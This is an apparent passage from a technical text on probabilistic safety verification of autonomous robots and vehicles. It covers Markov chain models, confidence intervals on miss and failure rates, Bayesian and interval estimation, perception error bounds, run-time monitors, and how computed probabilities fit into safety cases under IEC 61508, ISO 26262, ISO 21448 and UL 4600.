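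Calculations on a model cannot reveal a situation that the model leaves out. The best protection is to derive the states from a systematic list of operating conditions. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) does this for a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. It describes the vehicle's surroundings with four yes-or-no questions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether a fixed obstacle is in its path, whether a person is present, and whether another robot is present. The answers define a grid of 16 situations.

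Tests then supply the probability of moving from each situation to another, or to a failure state. For example, a vehicle with nothing nearby meets another robot in the next step with probability 0.05, meets a person with probability 0.03 and fails with probability 0.01. These probabilities define a discrete-time Markov chain. The probability of failure in fewer than ten steps ranges from 11% to 44%, depending on the starting situation.

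The chance of failure is highest for a vehicle with only another robot nearby and lowest for one with an obstacle, a person and another robot nearby. With nothing nearby, it is 20%. Perhaps the vehicle slows down in crowded places, or perhaps there were too few tests to rank the situations. Proma and colleagues don't report the number of tests or any confidence intervals. If the 0.01 came from one failure in 100 tests, the true value could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

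They also assume that four situations never occurred in testing, and leave them out of the chain. In all four, the vehicle passes through a door with an obstacle in its path, although their hazard analysis had identified doorways as critical. They acknowledge that the method can omit rare but dangerous situations in this way. The grid shows which combinations are untested, so an engineer can stage them, but it can't show that a question is missing, such as whether the floor is wet.

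An engineer can also look for unmodelled situations in the fleet's logs. If 10,000 robot-hours of logs contain none, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate is still about 3 per 10,000 robot-hours. In the worked case below, the net predicts only 0.2 hazards over the same period. Not every unmodelled situation is dangerous, but the risk from these situations could easily exceed the risk computed from the model.

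### Delays with the wrong shape

A model can give the wrong answer even when its mean delays are correct. Suppose 90% of repairs take one hour, while the other 10% have to wait for a spare part and take eleven. The mean is two hours, which matches an exponential delay with a rate of 0.5 per hour. With that delay in the net, a repair has a 98% chance of taking less than eight hours. The real figure is 90%, so the model would wrongly show that the fleet meets a 95% requirement.

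Some results don't depend on the shape of the delay distribution. For example, if a robot has its own repair crew, the share of time it spends in repair depends only on the mean times to failure and repair. Results about deadlines and queues are more sensitive to the shape, so the engineer should compare the recorded durations with the assumed distribution and, if they differ, build the delay from several exponential stages.

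### Two misses in 1,000 trials

Even if the net has the right structure, its rates come from limited data. Suppose the operator of the three robots introduces 1,000 artificial faults and the monitor misses two. The estimated miss rate is 0.2%, but a somewhat better or worse monitor could easily have produced the same result.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of miss rates compatible with the test. For two misses in 1,000 trials, it is 0.024% to 0.72%. If the true miss rate were 0.72%, the probability of two or fewer misses would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.024%, the probability of two or more would be 2.5%.

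The earlier rough calculation for the three robots gives the probability of a hazard within 100 hours as about 1 − e^(−2.94m), where m is the miss rate.

| | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.024% | 0.2% | 0.72% |
| Hazard in an eight-hour shift | 0.006% | 0.047% | 0.17% |
| Hazard within 100 hours | 0.07% | 0.59% | 2.1% |

The earlier requirement allowed a 1% chance of a hazard within 100 hours. The estimate is well below this limit, but the upper end of its range is twice the limit, so the test doesn't show whether the system meets the requirement. As calculated earlier, the miss rate must be at most 0.34%. To bring the upper end of the miss rate's range below that value, the operator would need about 1,080 trials without a miss, or about 7,000 if the monitor continued to miss 0.2% of faults.

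The failure rate is uncertain too. If the figure of 0.01 per hour came from ten faults in 1,000 robot-hours, its 95% interval is 0.0048 to 0.0184 per hour. The chance of a hazard within 100 hours is 3.8% at the worst ends of both intervals and 0.03% at the best ends. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing its true value, so the chance that neither misses is at least 90%.

These intervals account only for the limited number of trials. If the artificial faults are easier to detect than real ones, more trials will give a narrower interval around the wrong value.

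### Formulas, intervals and prior knowledge

Parametric model checking returns a formula in the unknown rates, like the one for the shuttle's conflicts. For the three robots, the expected number of robot-hours before a hazard is 1/(λm), where λ is the failure rate and m is the miss rate. Halving the miss rate therefore doubles that number, whatever the failure rate is.

Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, use such formulas in reverse. People who run robots often know how frequently a whole task succeeds, but not the probability of each step in the model. In one example, a fruit-picking robot positions itself correctly with probability 0.9. It then fails to pick the fruit with probability x, and after a failed attempt it tries again with probability y. The probability of success is

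0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

A similar formula gives the average duration. If past missions succeeded 80% of the time and took 4.75 seconds on average, the two formulas give x = 0.32 and y = 0.81. A third formula predicts an average energy use of 2.84 units, which nobody had measured. Gerasimou and Zhao search for probability distributions instead of single values, so that the uncertainty carries over to the prediction. In a controlled test, the averages they recovered were within 0.004 of the true values. However, the true values came from the same model, so the test doesn't show what happens if the model leaves out a step.

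An interval model instead gives each uncertain probability a range, and the software finds the worst result over those ranges. This is similar to a Markov decision process in which an opponent picks the probabilities. The result can be too pessimistic if the same unknown appears more than once. Suppose a collision requires a door to be open on a robot's first trip and closed on its second, and the probability p that the door is open is between 0.2 and 0.8. A parametric model gives p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. An interval model can use p = 0.8 for the first trip and p = 0.2 for the second, giving 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

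Bayesian estimation combines test results with earlier knowledge. If the earlier estimate is p₀ and carries as much weight as n₀ trials, then k misses in n new trials give an updated estimate of

(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose the operator of the three robots had earlier estimated a miss rate of 1% and gave that estimate the same weight as 200 trials. Combining it with the two misses in 1,000 trials gives a miss rate of 0.33%, and the probability of a hazard within 100 hours is then 0.98%, just below the limit. If the earlier estimate had the weight of 400 trials, that probability would be 1.3%, and the fleet would fail. Whether the fleet passes therefore depends on the weight given to the earlier estimate, and it is hard to justify an exact weight.

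Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by using ranges for both the earlier estimate and its weight. For example, if the earlier estimate lies between 0.1% and 1% and has the weight of 100 to 300 trials, the updated miss rate lies between 0.18% and 0.38%, which puts the probability of a hazard between 0.52% and 1.1%. The range also widens when new data contradict earlier beliefs, so the engineer can see that something may have changed.

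They tested the method on missions of their underwater robot, all simulated in PRISM with values based on a real project, although the abstract mentions data from a real deployment. Using 49 earlier missions to predict the next one, they computed a probability of 86% to 96% for completing the mission and 0.08% to 0.16% for a catastrophic failure. Because the missions were simulated, the estimates can be checked against the true values. For one transition, the true probability was 0.1%, below the estimated range of 0.14% to 0.32%. The method bounds an average over the engineer's beliefs, so its range doesn't have the same guarantee as a confidence interval.

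Catastrophic failures need separate treatment because engineers usually redesign a robot after one occurs, which makes the old data obsolete. Zhao and colleagues therefore start from a single belief, such as 90% confidence that a particular failure is impossible, and find the most pessimistic estimate consistent with that belief and the failure-free record. After 1,000 exposures without a failure, the expected failure probability is at most about 0.004%. With only 50% initial confidence, this upper limit is nine times higher. The lower figure therefore depends mostly on the initial belief, which needs its own evidence.

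### Failures that overlap

The operator could add a second monitor, which also misses two faults in 1,000 trials. If the monitors fail independently, both miss the same fault at most 0.0052% of the time, using the upper end of the interval for each miss rate. The probability of a hazard within 100 hours is then at most 0.015%. But like the two perception channels in fog, the monitors may miss the same faults. Without evidence about how often they do, the bound remains 2.1%, as with one monitor.

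*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more general calculation of this kind, for software agents instead of vehicles. The engineer supplies bounds on individual failure probabilities and specifies whether failures are independent, positively correlated or negatively so. An optimisation then bounds the probability that the agent breaks a rule.

The best evidence about overlap comes from testing both monitors on the same faults. If 1,000 joint trials contain no shared misses, the upper bound on the overlap is 0.37%, and the probability of a hazard is at most 1.1%. That is about half the bound for one monitor, but it still exceeds the limit and is far above the figure for independent failures.

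### Learned controllers and learned perception

Neural networks make it harder to choose both the states and the rates, because nobody designed their errors. In an early approach from 2021, Dong and colleagues trained a network to steer a small robot around obstacles, then ignored the network's internal workings. The five states of their Markov chain are the four distance-based risk levels described earlier and a crash. They estimated the probability of each move between states by counting how often it occurred in 300 runs.

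With more sensor noise, the robot crashed more often but its resilience appeared to improve. One likely reason is that the resilience measure included only successful missions, so the worst runs, which ended in crashes, weren't counted. Dong and colleagues also found that further training stabilised resilience but didn't improve it, because the training didn't reward resilience.

The chain has two weaknesses as safety evidence. The counts have no confidence intervals, although the results changed little after 300 runs. The states also omit speed and direction, so a robot driving towards a wall is in the same state as one driving away from it at the same distance. An engineer can test for this problem by checking whether the next state in the recorded runs depends on earlier states as well as the present one.

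Later work focuses on perception and bounds its errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the output of perception, such as a car's estimated position in its lane, as the true value plus an error. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to bound this error. With 999 examples, the next error will be no larger than the 950th smallest example error at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the next image comes from the same source as the examples, so it can fail if a new controller takes the car to places where the camera performs worse.

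Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid that problem by estimating the errors separately for each true state, so visiting a difficult state more often doesn't change its error rate. They give each error rate a Clopper–Pearson interval and use the intervals in a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions while the machine is running.

One of their calculations can be adapted to a robot at the entrance to an aisle. The robot's earlier observations put the probability that the aisle is clear between 0.4 and 0.6, and its camera now reports "clear". The camera gives this report with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the aisle really is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it isn't. In the worst case, the probability that the aisle is clear is now

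(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

In the best case it is 0.87. If the robot may enter only when the probability is at least 0.6, the shield makes it wait.

This shield and its variants were safer than earlier methods on four test problems, including one in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling has no guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates stay within the learned intervals, and intervals learned from labelled images without fog are unreliable in fog.

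### Checking again while the vehicle runs

A software update, a new floor layout or worn brakes can invalidate the model's rates. The obvious remedy is to re-estimate the rates during operation and check the requirement again. Zhao and colleagues did this at every step of a simulated mission. The bounds on the probability of success widened during the first 100 steps, because the robot had not yet found the valve panel, and narrowed when it did.

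Old data can hide a recent change. Suppose an update raises the warehouse monitor's miss rate to 5%, and the monitor misses five of the next 100 faults. Pooling these with the original trials gives 7 misses in 1,100, or 0.64%, while the new data alone give 5%. An engineer can give recent data more weight or discard the old data after every update, but both options rely on less data, so the intervals are wider.

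Faults that the monitor misses are also hard to observe because they produce no alarm. Even if staff later discovered them all, the three robots would take almost four years of continuous operation to produce 1,000 natural faults. The operator therefore has to keep introducing artificial faults.

Run-time monitors instead estimate how dangerous the present situation is. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a Markov model from simulated runs, with an interval for each probability. The monitor doesn't have access to the true state, so it uses a series of uncertain observations to compute the highest probability, given those intervals, of an accident within the next few steps.

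In one test, a robot tracked another robot's position. A monitor that used a single value for each probability underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, mostly by a small amount, while a monitor that used intervals almost never did. On a larger version with 2,161 states, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate and the single-value monitor took 1.8 milliseconds. A model of an airport runway with 21,520 states was too large for the computation to finish within 12 hours.

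Skurka and colleagues also hid some variables from the learning software. In one of these tests, based on the board game snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor substantially underestimated the risk, since wider intervals can compensate for scarce data but not for a missing variable.

Monitoring can be fast enough for a moving car. In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) connected their monitor to a self-driving system in a city simulator. The monitor generates many possible versions of the current sensor signals, using a noise model fitted to past measurements, and counts how many satisfy the safety formula. During a 15-minute drive, it processed each set of readings in a median of 0.64 milliseconds. At a crowded junction, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision for the next ten seconds fell to 0.94, below the required 0.99. The car slowed down, and the probability was back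 above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds. A monitor without probabilities had detected no problem because the car was still correctly positioned in its lane.

The limit of 0.99 makes sense as a trigger for caution, but not as an acceptable level of risk. A car that stayed exactly at the limit would have a 1% chance of a collision every ten seconds, or about 3.6 collisions per hour. In another test, the monitor checked 60 requirements on a small computer in a real vehicle for two hours without missing a deadline. That is good evidence of its speed but doesn't show whether the monitor's probabilities were accurate.

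### What a computed probability adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Probabilistic model checking can support the part of the argument about how faults, monitors and repairs combine. It can also turn a safety limit into a test target, such as a miss rate of at most 0.34%. Comparisons between designs are often more trustworthy than absolute probabilities, because an error in a shared rate affects both designs. The rest of the argument has to show that the rates are correct and the list of hazards is complete.

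Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that engineers can use the method to assess safety integrity levels, which set acceptable failure probabilities or rates. The warehouse study by Proma and colleagues refers to level 2 of the industrial standard IEC 61508, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for systems in continuous use. A model with at least an 11% chance of failure in fewer than ten steps illustrates a method, but it could hardly support a claim that a system meets this level.

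The main automotive standards don't require probabilistic model checking, and they ask for different kinds of evidence:

- ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, which suit a Markov model well. At its strictest grade, for example, at most 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware may come from faults that directly violate a safety goal. It sets no failure rate for software, and relies on requirements for development and testing instead. Engineers must also consider whether an error in an analysis tool could hide a fault.
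- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Developers must show that the remaining risk from known dangerous scenarios is acceptable, and must search for unknown ones. A model can help with the known scenarios once tests have supplied the error rates.
- UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a pass mark for the vehicle's safety. It also requires developers to monitor whether the assumptions in the safety case remain true after release.

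For the warehouse fleet, one such measure could be the share of artificial faults that the monitor misses. If the upper end of the interval for that share rose above 0.34%, the operator could no longer rely on the original calculation and would have to restrict the robots or improve the monitor.
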